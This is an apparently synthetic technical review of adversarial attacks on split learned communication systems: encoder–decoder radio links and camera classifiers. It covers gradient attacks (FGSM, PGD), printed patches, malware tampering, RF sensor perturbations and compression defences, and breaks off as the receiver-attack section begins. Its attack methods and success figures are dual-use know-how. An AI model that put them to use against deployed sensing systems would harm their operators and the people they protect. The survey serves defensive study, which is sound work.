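# Attack points in split learned systems: the sensing input, the receiver input and training

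## How a split system works and where it can be attacked

A split learned system divides one job between two neural networks at opposite ends of a communication link. The encoder runs on an edge device, such as a camera, drone or phone, and turns what the sensor records into a short list of numbers, the latent features, which the device sends by radio. The decoder, at the receiver, turns whatever arrives into a label, a rebuilt image, or both. Researchers have developed the idea under several names (deep joint source-channel coding, semantic communication, task-oriented communication, split computing). These approaches differ more in emphasis than in their security problems.

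These systems are mostly research designs so far. Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues (2024) report in *Joint Source-Channel Coding* that all digital communication systems at the time still kept compression and error correction separate. But researchers have serious applications in mind. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, describe a surveillance system in which cameras send images to a security centre, where detecting an intruder matters more than receiving a clear picture.

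### From the camera to the decision

We write $x$ for the image. *Will 6G be Semantic Communications?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2024) uses images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. In one setting, the encoder reduces these to 20 numbers, each of which takes one channel use, meaning one transmitted symbol. The device therefore sends about 0.65% as many numbers as the camera recorded.

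The device must also respect a power limit. The usual way to enforce it appears in Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz (2018), in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*, an early and much-copied design known as DeepJSCC. If $\tilde z$ is the raw output of the encoder, a list of $k$ complex numbers, the device sends

$$z = \sqrt{kP}\,\frac{\tilde z}{\lVert \tilde z \rVert_2},$$

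which fixes the average power per symbol at $P$. Training can shape the pattern of the symbols but cannot make the whole transmission louder. With this step counted as part of the encoder, $z = f(x)$.

The link then distorts the symbols, and the receiver gets

$$y = hz + n.$$

Here $n$ is noise, a fresh random value for every symbol with variance $\sigma^2$, and $h$ is the gain of the radio path. Setting $h = 1$ gives the additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN) channel, the simplest model. In Rayleigh fading, which represents a signal arriving by many reflected paths, $h$ is a random complex number. In the common block version, a single draw of $h$ applies to every symbol of an image, so a fade weakens and rotates all of them together. A receiver that knows $h$ can undo the fade by dividing by it, which gives $y/h = z + n/h$. *Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) does this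 in a text-transmission system. The division returns the features to their proper size, but in a deep fade (a small $h$) it greatly enlarges the noise.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how good the link is:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\ \text{dB}.$$

At 0 dB the signal and the noise have equal power, and at 10 dB the signal has ten times as much. Under fading, this signal-to-noise ratio is an average, and the ratio for any one image is $|h|^2P/\sigma^2$.

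Finally the decoder computes $g(y)$. If it rebuilds the image, the usual measure of failure is the reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. If it names what the image shows, the measure is the task loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct class $c$. Many systems combine the two. In the 2022 surveillance paper, Sagduyu and colleagues train on the reconstruction loss plus 0.2 times the amount by which the classifier's loss exceeds a threshold. An attack can leave the reconstruction loss low and still ruin the task.

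### Joint training through a simulated channel

Nobody writes down a code for the encoder to use. The designer places a simulated channel between the two networks, as a layer with no weights of its own, and trains the whole chain at once:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,h,n}\Big[L\big(g(h f(x) + n)\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the reconstruction loss, the task loss or a weighted sum. Each pass draws new noise, and a new $h$ if the model includes fading. The error at the decoder's output flows backwards through the decoder, through the channel and into the encoder, and both networks adjust. The only condition on the channel, as Bourtsoulatze and colleagues point out, is that its transfer function be differentiable, so that the error signal can pass. For $y = hz + n$ this is trivially true.

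Joint training teaches the encoder to produce features that survive the noise and the decoder to interpret them. Networks trained separately work poorly together. In the surveillance paper, a classifier trained only on clean images lost accuracy on images rebuilt after a noisy link, so Sagduyu and colleagues alternately retrained the transmission networks and the classifier over several rounds.

A conventional link works in separate stages. The transmitter compresses the image with a standard method such as JPEG, adds an error-correcting code, and maps the resulting bits onto a fixed set of signal points, called the constellation. The receiver reverses these steps to reconstruct the image, which then goes to a classifier. Shannon's separation theorem justifies this design. Suppose a system must carry $r$ source symbols per channel use, describing one source symbol with acceptable distortion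 $D$ takes $R(D)$ bits, and the channel can carry $C$ bits per use. If $rR(D) < C$, separately designed compression and error correction can achieve this rate and distortion.

The theorem, however, assumes infinitely long blocks of data. For short blocks, Gündüz and colleagues explain, the best joint code beats the best separate pair of compression and error-correction codes. Conventional links also have a cliff effect. If the channel is worse than the designer planned for, decoding fails abruptly, and if it is better, the picture does not improve. A learned link degrades gradually as the channel worsens. The separate design has remained in use because it is modular, with compression and error correction designed independently so that one network can carry any kind of data.

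Sending only what the task needs also reduces the data transmitted and the size of the networks. *Task-Oriented Communications for NextG* (Sagduyu, Ulukus and Yener, 2022) compares three ways for a base station to learn the class of a radio signal captured by an edge device. Classifying on the device works well but needs processing power there and exposes the classifier if an adversary captures the device. Sending the whole signal and classifying it at the base station took networks with 93,606 trainable parameters and was less accurate. Jointly training one network on the device and another at the base station took 25,276 parameters, sent one complex sample instead of 64, and came close to the accuracy of a classifier that gets the signal directly, without a channel.

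The gains come with greater exposure to attack. A conventional receiver assigns each symbol to one of the allowed signal points, and the error-correcting code repairs occasional mistakes, so a small disturbance usually has no effect on the output. DeepJSCC removes this fixed set of points, called a constellation. Its encoder may send any complex value within the power limit, and its decoder responds to every small shift in the received signal. A later design, *DeepJSCC-Q* (2021), restores a restricted set of signal points with little loss of image quality. Sadeghi and Larsson provide some experimental support for the contrast in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (2019), where they found a classical code more robust than a learned link. Joint training also relies on a differentiable path through the system, which an attacker can follow backwards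 to find the change to the input that would do the most harm.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to a network's input, calculated to make the output wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard account of why small changes suffice. For a single linear unit with weights $w$, adding $\delta$ to the input changes the output by $w^\top\delta$. If no element of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the most effective choice is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which changes the output by $\varepsilon m d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the number of inputs, so in an image of 3,072 values, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same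 size has no such effect because its contributions average to zero. An adversarial radio signal differs in the same way from plain jamming, in which the attacker transmits noise.

The attacker's budget is a limit on the size of $\delta$, measured by a norm. For images the usual choice is the maximum norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, under which no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A typical setting is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of a digital image. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to test defences. For a radio signal the natural limit is average power, $\frac{1}{k}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \le P_A$, where $P_A$ is the average power the attacker's transmitter may use per symbol. The two budgets have different units and there is no obviously right way to convert between them, so it will be hard to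 say which end of the link is weaker.

An untargeted attack aims at any wrong answer, and a targeted one at a particular wrong answer. For the surveillance camera, an attacker who wants the label "empty room" needs a targeted attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also due to Goodfellow and colleagues, handles both in a single step. Write $L(x, c)$ for the task loss of the whole chain when image $x$ enters it and $c$ is the correct class. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss grows. The untargeted attack moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

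$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, c)\big).$$

For a targeted attack on class $t$ the attacker lowers the loss of the desired wrong answer, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out alongside the untargeted form:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big).$$

One step relies on the loss being roughly linear over the whole distance, which it often is not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

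$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\Big(x_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, c)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back within the budget around the original image whenever it falls outside. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits the iterated form to Kurakin and colleagues and reports that it outperformed the single step. PGD became the standard test after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured, with good experimental support but no proof, that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

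Two papers that both report "PGD" may not have run comparable attacks, because the name does not fix the attack's strength. In their layer-wise experiments, Slim and colleagues deliberately set the step to 1 and the budget to 0.3, so every step overshoots and the projection returns each coordinate to exactly plus or minus 0.3. This is a different search from one that approaches the boundary in small steps.

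To perturb the camera image in a split system, the attacker needs the gradient of the entire chain: encoder, channel, decoder and any classifier after it. The noise on the link has not yet occurred when the attacker perturbs the image, so the attacker has to sample it or average over it. To perturb the received signal, the attacker replaces $x$ with $y$ in the formulas and needs only the gradient of the components after the antenna. The surveillance paper computes its two attacks this way.

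A white-box attacker knows the networks' weights and can calculate these gradients directly. In wireless research, the term often implies more knowledge than this. In *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats*, Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026) assume that the white-box attacker also knows the current state of the radio channel and the transmit settings that the system has just selected. An attacker needs to obtain the weights only once, but a fading channel keeps changing, so the attacker must estimate it repeatedly and from a different position. White-box results of this kind are best read as a worst case.

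A black-box attacker does not have the weights. They can train a substitute network and attack that, since a perturbation made for one network often fools another, or they can query the real system and estimate from its outputs which changes do harm. An attacker who does have the weights can also work without gradients. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) searches for white-box attack signals with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most damaging candidates.

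### Two networks, two places to attack

Most later work follows the attack points that Sagduyu, Ulukus and Yener identified in their paper on task-oriented communications. They reasoned that a system with two neural networks has two inputs an adversary can manipulate: the sensing data at the edge device and the signal the base station receives over the wireless link. An adversary can attack either input in training, in testing, or in both. A backdoor attack uses both stages: the adversary plants a trigger in training and activates it in testing.

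Sadeghi and Larsson had already attacked the receiver in 2019 by perturbing the decoder's input, in a system that carried plain messages and had no sensor to attack. The 2022 paper added a view of the whole chain. Its own experiments with adversarial perturbations covered only the sensing input, but the surveillance paper of the same year, which shares its three authors, tested attacks on both inputs, separately and together.

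In symbols, a sensing-input attack replaces $f(x)$ with $f(x + \delta_x)$, and everything downstream operates normally on a false picture. A receiver-input attack by radio leaves the encoder alone and changes the received signal to

$$y = hz + h_A\delta + n,$$

where $h_A$ is the gain of the path from the attacker to the receiver. A training-time attack leaves no mark in either formula, because it changes the functions $f$ and $g$ themselves. Meng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications*, add an opportunity between training and use, when finished models travel across a network to the devices that will run them and an attacker can block or forge parts of them.

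The category of an attack depends on which network takes in the perturbation first. An over-the-air attack is not necessarily an attack at the receiver. In the task-oriented paper, the edge device's sensor is itself a radio that picks up signals from other transmitters, so the attack on its sensing input also travels as a radio wave.

### What "receiver attack" can mean

Papers on attacks beyond the encoder describe at least three situations, which require very different access. The attacker may add a signal in the air, alter features in transit, or tamper inside a device.

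The attacker who adds a signal in the air needs a transmitter within range and no access to anyone's equipment. The perturbation lands on top of the legitimate signal and cannot remove it. It also has to be ready before the attacker knows what the device will send, which is why Sadeghi and Larsson built one that works whatever the message. Power is the natural budget, and two ratios express it. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares the attacker's power with the noise, and the attack-to-signal ratio compares it with the legitimate signal. With all powers taken at the receiver,

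$$\text{PNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{|h_A|^2P_A}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{attack-to-signal ratio} = 10\log_{10}\frac{|h_A|^2P_A}{|h|^2P}.$$

The PNR is then the SNR at the receiver plus the attack-to-signal ratio. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise (a PNR of 0 dB) has a tenth of the signal's power.

Authors measure these ratios at different points. Sadeghi and Larsson use received powers. Fallahreyhani and colleagues, in the TwinViT paper, quote the ratio of transmitted powers, $P_A/P$, and define the received version separately. If an attacker has a tenth of the device's transmit power but a path to the receiver with ten times the power gain, the transmitted ratio is 0.1 and the received ratio is 1. The reference noise for the PNR also differs between papers. The surveillance paper uses the noise at the receiver and the task-oriented paper uses the noise in the sensing data,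 so equal PNRs from the two describe different attacks.

An attacker who alters features in transit sits on the network between the two devices. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) assumes a man in the middle who can intercept the features and change them unnoticed. The attacker sees $z$ before choosing $\delta$, and the decoder receives $z + \delta$. Transmit power does not limit the change. Unlike pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, latent features have no bound except the computer's number format, as Zhang and colleagues observe. They still impose a norm limit, arguing that it is a sensible starting point for measuring robustness. The limit is reasonable for that purpose, but an attacker who can rewrite every feature has little reason to keep the change small, other than to avoid detection.

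Tampering inside a device requires access to its software. Slim and colleagues assume this access comes from an insider, a malicious program sharing the edge device, or altered firmware between two processing stages. They inject perturbations at three depths of the transmitter and state that nothing adversarial happens over the air. Their attack corrupts the same latent features as a receiver-input attack, but does so before the channel, so noise and fading affect the perturbation as well as the signal. A perturbation at either of the two earlier depths must also pass through the last encoding layers and the power normalisation. Published weights let an outsider calculate the perturbation in advance, but, as Slim and colleagues acknowledge, the outsider must still get into the transmitter to insert it.

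## Attacks on what the sensor records

An attack on the sensing input reaches the receiver inside a legitimate signal, because the device encodes and transmits the altered data as it would any other data.

### From the loss back to the pixels

Suppose the attacker has copies of both networks and a camera image $x$ of class $c$. They run the image through the encoder, draw random noise and fading for a simulated channel, run the decoder on the result and compute the task loss. Then they work backwards. If we treat each complex symbol as two real numbers, the chain rule gives

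$$\nabla_x L = J_f(x)^\top\,H^\top\,\nabla_y L.$$

The calculation runs from right to left. The decoder supplies $\nabla_y L$, the change in the loss for a small change in each received value. The matrix $H$ represents multiplication by the channel gain $h$, and multiplying by its transpose propagates the gradient back through the channel. The encoder's Jacobian, $J_f(x)$, is a matrix of how strongly each transmitted value responds to each pixel. The product is one number per pixel, which is all that FGSM or PGD needs.

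The noise $n$ only shifts the point $y$ at which the attacker evaluates the decoder's gradient. It is not a factor in the formula because adding a fixed value to a signal does not change its derivative. An attacker can average over many random channels to depend less on any single draw.

The attacker then runs PGD on the image with this gradient, keeping both networks fixed. In the TwinViT paper, Fallahreyhani and colleagues let the attacker raise the reconstruction loss, the task loss or a weighted combination. If the attacker raises only the task loss, the reconstructed image may still look normal to a guard watching the screen.

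The encoder's power limit restricts the attacker a little. The device scales its raw output $\tilde z$ to a fixed total power, and the derivative of that scaling is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \tilde z} = \frac{\sqrt{kP}}{\lVert\tilde z\rVert_2}\left(I - \frac{\tilde z\tilde z^\top}{\lVert\tilde z\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

The bracket removes any change along $\tilde z$, so a perturbed image can change the pattern of the symbols but not the device's transmit power. A power meter on the link would therefore show nothing unusual.

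### What the attacker needs and can do without

For a camera system, the attacker does not need a transmitter, because the victim's device sends the perturbed features at full power. Timing is also easy, because a sticker on a wall is in every frame and malware in the camera software runs whenever the software does.

The attacker also does not need to know the current state of the channel. If the receiver corrects for fading by dividing by $h$, the perturbed features arrive at their proper scale, and $h$ affects only how much noise is added to them. In the adaptive system of Fallahreyhani and colleagues, the attacker knows the current channel and the transmit settings, which is more than a sensing-input attack requires. This attacker still does not know future channels or the internal state of the controller that picks the settings.

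The attacker needs a way to reach the scene, the sensor or the software, and some knowledge of the networks. Stealing a network from a device is often practical. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviews a study in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. In another study it covers, researchers converted compiled phone models back into a form that yields gradients. PGD then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for black-box methods.

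Those were complete models, but a camera stolen from a split system contains only the encoder, and the gradient formula also needs the decoder. The attacker can run their own labelled images through the stolen encoder and train a substitute decoder on the features. They can also ignore the decoder and look for a perturbation that makes one image's features resemble another's.

### Objects and light in front of a camera

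An attacker outside the device has to put something in view because they cannot set individual pixels. They usually use an adversarial patch, which is a pattern printed on a sign, a wall or clothing. The patch is limited to a small area, but it can change the colours there as much as the printer allows, so the limit of 8/255 per pixel does not apply.

The pattern must still work after printing, from different distances and at different angles. The standard method is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimises the patch $p$ over random views:

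$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L\big(t(x,p),\,c\big)\big].$$

Each $t$ places the patch in the image with a random size, rotation, perspective and brightness.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how well printed patches work when the camera moves away from the view they were designed for. They attached patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs per scene. The attacker had the classifier's weights and aimed for a specific wrong label. The patches succeeded in 45.26% of all photographs, but the rate varied greatly with distance and angle. From less than a metre away and within 15 degrees of straight on, it was 62.57%. At the same distance but more than 45 degrees to the side, it was 0.19%. Beyond three metres, it was 20% to 25%.

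Angle alone does not explain the results, because the most oblique views at one to three metres had a success rate of 66.89%, the highest of any group. This may reflect which objects and views happened to fall into that group. Researchers often warp a digital copy of the patch and paste it into a photograph instead of testing a printed one. For the close, oblique views, this method predicted 59.85% success, but the printed patch had almost none. Published claims of robustness to viewpoint based on pasted patches therefore need some caution.

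Yuan and Zhang also tested which parts of the optimisation help, using rendered versions of real scenes. Without expectation over transformation, a patch had almost no effect away from its original view. Training only on geometric changes recovered most of the benefit, while training only on blur, noise and image compression recovered almost none.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested patches meant to hide people from a detector. The test covered 30 types of patch, five light levels and three distances up to nine metres, with 540 frames from a phone camera. The patches worked less well in brighter light and at greater distance. As the camera moved away, the detector's average precision, a score that penalises both missed people and false alarms, rose from 60% to 85%. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also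 reports that the effect fades with distance, but with large spikes against the trend, which may come from ambient light and losses in the camera.

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters on the road that make a car's vision system detect an object that is not there. Posters designed to look like ordinary road surface depend on accurate colour, so lighting, printing errors and reflections largely decide whether they work. These affect garish posters less, so an attacker who wants to escape human notice gives up some reliability. Wrinkling or partly covering a poster only moved the false object. The experimenters did not test rain or darkness and expected both designs to do badly there.

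Other results are more favourable to the attacker:

- *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested clothing that hides its wearer from a thermal camera, with 1,200 images per condition. It succeeded in 78.08% of images in sunshine, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog.
- *AdvSerial* (2026) targets pedestrian detectors on roadside infrastructure, which are close to the surveillance cameras of the split-system literature. Success peaked at 79.17% on clear nights and in foggy rain. On sunny days reflections held it down, although the detector's average precision still fell from 71.44% to about 46%.
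- *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) projects light that many cameras record and people cannot see. Outdoors, attacks on road-sign recognition succeeded between 70% and 100% of the time, depending on the sign and the wrong answer wanted. The main scenarios used only ten perturbations each, and the experimenters first aligned the projector by watching the camera's live feed, which an outsider would not normally have.

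*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists other attack methods, including stickers on the camera, lasers, shadows, and attacks on the rolling shutter, which many cameras use to record an image line by line. Several of these do not require access to the network's weights.

Physical attacks on cameras work, but only within a limited range of positions and lighting. A fixed surveillance camera is easier to attack than a camera on a moving car because the attacker knows its position and angle in advance. None of these tests included an encoder and a noisy link between the camera and the classifier, so nobody has shown how much of a printed patch's effect remains after compression and transmission.

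### Altering the sample inside the device

Malware in the camera's software avoids the problems of printing, distance and light. It can add the exact perturbation computed from the gradient, and nothing unusual appears in the scene. Digital white-box experiments match this attacker best.

A cruder malware attack changes image parameters during preprocessing, before the model runs. In one study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, code injected to do this compromised 81.56% of 320 apps built with the ML Kit toolkit. The attackers needed no knowledge of the models.

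On a phone that does its own classification, malware with enough access could overwrite the answer. A split system computes the answer at the receiver, so malware on the edge device has to alter the image or the features instead. An attacker who fully controls the image could still replay an earlier picture of an empty room, without computing any gradients. A small, carefully calculated perturbation is needed only if someone compares the image with the scene, or if the malware can make only small changes.

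### Radio signals sent into a sensor

Some edge devices sense radio waves instead of light. An attacker can reach these sensors from a distance by transmitting, but loses the advantages described above, because the attack requires a transmitter and again depends on timing and the path to the sensor.

Sagduyu and colleagues ran an early experiment on this kind of attack in their 2022 paper on task-oriented communications. In their system, a base station classifies radio signals that an edge device picks up. One intended use is detecting radar in a band that commercial networks share with government users. The device records 64 I/Q samples, each a pair of numbers that together give the wave's amplitude and phase at one instant, and compresses all 128 numbers into one transmitted symbol. The base station must distinguish BPSK, a modulation type that carries data in two possible phases, from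 QPSK, which uses four.

The attacker perturbed only the sensing input, applying FGSM through the whole chain and limiting the perturbation's power relative to the noise in the sensing data. At a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of -5 dB, where the perturbation has about a third of the noise power, accuracy fell to 0.19 under the targeted attack and 0.27 under the untargeted one. Gaussian noise of the same power left it at 0.88 and 0.91, respectively. Guessing would give 0.5, so the attack usually made the classifier choose the wrong label. At 0 dB, accuracy was 0.07 under the targeted attack and 0.16 under the untargeted one.

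With only two classes, any error produces the other label, so "targeted" and "untargeted" differ only in which signals they cover. The targeted figure covers BPSK signals that the attacker wants the base station to label QPSK, and the untargeted figure averages both directions. If the two types are equally common, accuracy on QPSK signals under attack must have been about 0.35, so the attack was less effective in that direction. All the figures are averages over SNRs from 0 to 10 dB, both at the sensor and on the link, which hides how the attack depends on either.

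The experiment makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. FGSM calculates a separate perturbation for each recording, so a real transmitter would have to know the 64 samples before they reached the sensor and then send a signal aligned with them in time and phase.

Later work relaxes the first requirement. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker optimises over many inputs and adds to all of them, so the attacker need not know the next sample. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one on a system that recognises ten low-power radio devices by small imperfections in their hardware. With full knowledge and a fresh perturbation for every packet, FGSM caused errors on 87.2% of packets and PGD on 96.2%. A universal perturbation prepared with other devices and a substitute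 network still caused errors on 81.7%. But Ma and colleagues added the perturbation digitally, directly to the classifier's input, which they describe as the worst case.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, explain why researchers take the shortcut of perturbing recorded measurements instead of the radio signal. The systems they studied recognise people's activities or identities from channel state information (CSI), the receiver's measurement of how the radio path weakens and shifts a Wi-Fi signal at each frequency. These systems are not split, since the edge device does its own classification, but the attack on the sensor is the same. Before a Wi-Fi receiver produces CSI, it adjusts its gain and synchronises with the incoming packet. These steps have no useful derivative, so an attacker cannot trace a gradient back through them to find the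 most harmful radio signal. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes therefore perturb the measurements after the receiver extracts them and before the classifier runs.

They call the result a strict upper bound because any radio signal ends up as some change to the measurements, and their attacker can make any change within an energy limit, including many that no radio signal could produce. The best digital attack must therefore do at least as much harm as the best over-the-air attack whose effect on the measurements has the same energy. The energy limit does not indicate how strong a transmitter the attacker would need. For malware that edits the measurements directly, the results are estimates of the attack itself, not a bound.

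The study also runs a constrained version of the attack to get closer to real signals. This version makes the perturbation vary smoothly over time and correlate across frequencies and antennas, as real radio channels do, and it penalises measurements that look unlike clean ones. The table gives average white-box success over five network designs and four energy limits, on laboratory data (NTU-Fi) and data from ordinary buildings (CSI-Bench).

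| Task and data | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Activity, CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identity, NTU-Fi | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% |

For activity recognition, physical constraints remove half to three quarters of the attacker's success. Similarly, when universal perturbations had a tenth of the signal's energy, the constraints cut their success rate from 59.1% to 30.3% on the laboratory data and from 72.3% to 20.5% on the other dataset. Attackers did much worse without the victim's weights. Perturbations made for one network and used on another succeeded 14.5% and 22.1% of the time at the highest energy limit. Success also varied by network, averaging 4.2% against the simplest design and 60.6% against the most vulnerable one on the laboratory data.

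In the last row of the table, the rate rises from 2.2% to 5.4% under the constraint, which suggests that the search missed better unconstrained attacks. Every constrained perturbation also satisfies the unconstrained limit, so the best unconstrained attack must be at least as strong as the best constrained one. The upper bound therefore describes an ideal attacker, and the measured rates may fall below it. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also conclude that identification is much harder to attack than activity recognition, but the comparison is unclear because they used targeted attacks for identification and untargeted ones for activities, and targeted attacks are generally harder.

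The 2022 simulation study did not check its constraints against real transmissions. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) reports real-time, over-the-air tests of an attack meant to stop unwanted surveillance. A software-defined radio estimates the channel from the known training signal in a Wi-Fi packet, calculates a perturbation with a trained network and transmits an altered training signal. The attack reduced activity recognition to the level of random guessing at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of -2 dB, or about 63% of the signal's power. In the 2022 simulation, a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of -5 dB corresponded to between 3% and 32% of the signal's power, depending on the SNR. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the 2026 tests show that a real radio attack on a sensor is possible.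 In this case, it required a strong signal and continual channel estimates.

### What compression removes

An encoder that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 20 numbers must discard most of its input, including most of any random noise added to it. The Jacobian $J_f(x)$ of such an encoder has 20 rows, so there are at least 3,052 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels leaves the transmitted features unchanged. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all directions, so on average only 20/3,072 of it, or 0.65%, falls in the directions the encoder responds to.

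An attacker who knows the encoder does not waste energy this way. The formula for $\nabla_x L$ ends with a multiplication by $J_f(x)^\top$, so the gradient lies entirely within the directions that the encoder preserves. FGSM takes the sign of the gradient, which moves the perturbation partly outside those directions but leaves it well aligned with them. The spectrum experiment is consistent with this, since the encoder kept two numbers out of 128 and the attack still reversed most of the answers.

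Compression can therefore protect the task only if training teaches the encoder to respond weakly to changes that have nothing to do with the correct answer. One training objective that encourages this is the information bottleneck, which maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\,I(Z;X).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ the correct label and $Z$ the compressed features, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The objective rewards the encoder for keeping information that predicts the label and penalizes it, with weight $\beta$, for all the information it keeps about the input.

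Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, asked whether the bottleneck's position in the network matters. Their deep version compresses at the second-to-last layer, after nearly all the processing. Their shallow version replaces only the first layers, roughly 1% of the network's parameters, with a small encoder. This encoder learns to reproduce the early features of a large existing network, so that they can serve many tasks.

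The shallow version was expected to protect less than the deep one because it has fewer layers in which to discard irrelevant detail and must keep information that other tasks might need. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for tree frogs, bullfrogs and tailed frogs. Shape and main colour are enough to tell these apart, so finer detail is redundant. A general-purpose encoder still keeps much of that detail, and an attacker can exploit it. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the shallow version needed 1.27 bits per pixel and the deep one 0.01.

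The study tested four white-box attacks on three sizes of ResNet, a common family of image classifiers, using three image datasets. The table shows selected results as accuracy lost, in percentage points. Besides FGSM, it includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and JSMA, which makes strong changes to a few influential pixels.

| Network, images and attack | No bottleneck | Shallow | Deep |
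|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), FGSM | 74.6 | 48.7 | 39.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-101, SVHN (house numbers), FGSM | 66.2 | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, FGSM | 39.7 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 38.0 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet, JSMA | 36.7 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

Both bottlenecks help a great deal. The deep one lost less accuracy than the shallow one in 35 of the study's 36 comparisons; the exception was FGSM against ResNet-101 on house numbers. The ratio between their losses was greatest for the largest network on the hardest task, where the shallow version lost nearly seven times as many points to JSMA as the deep one. Neither version protects well against FGSM, which suggests that bottlenecks are weakest against faint changes spread over the whole picture. Malware can make such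 changes, unlike a printed patch.

These figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting accuracy. The loss of 88.9 points on CIFAR-10 exceeds the study's 85.25% average accuracy on clean images, which is possible only if that network started well above the average. Attacks designed to make the smallest change that causes an error succeed by only a small margin, so the results may overstate the protection against them. The experiments test only compression, without a noisy link.

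The shallow design suits edge devices better, even though it protects less. Compression helps only if it adds less overhead on the device than it saves in transmission, which rules out running most of a large network on a camera. Furutanpey and colleagues point out that an accelerator chip can process a wide layer in parallel but must run the layers one after another, so a short delay requires few layers.

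A bottleneck can also create a new target. Many of these systems use a generative codec, an encoder and decoder that learn to compress data and rebuild it. Furutanpey and colleagues attacked such a codec with a method that disturbs the reconstruction and steers the encoder towards a different image. They used 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits and tried to make them all look like a "1". Accuracy on clean pictures was about 97%. Under attack, it fell to 52.26% for ResNet-18 with the deep bottleneck and 61.6% for the same network without one. The network with the bottleneck classified 1,802 pictures as "1", compared with 927 for the network without it.

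The results for the other two networks are less clear. With the bottleneck, ResNet-50 was slightly less accurate under attack, but it labeled only 1,126 images as "1", close to the number that really show a 1. ResNet-101 labeled 1,641 images as "1" with the bottleneck and 448 without it, yet it was slightly more accurate with the bottleneck (34.73% against 33.17%). The test used simple images and left out the shallow design that edge devices would use, but it does show that an encoder trained to resist attacks on the classifier can still be vulnerable to an attack on the codec.

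## Attacks on the signal that reaches the receiver

Compression does not protect against an attacker who transmits to the receiver, because the attack signal mixes with the features after they leave the encoder. But the attack signal must cross its own radio channel, which causes most of the practical difficulty for the attacker.

Let $a$ be the waveform the attacker transmits, with one complex value per channel use, and let $q$ be the gain of the attacker's path to the receiver. (These are the $\delta$ and $h_A$ of the earlier formula.) The receiver gets

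$$y = hz + n + qa.$$

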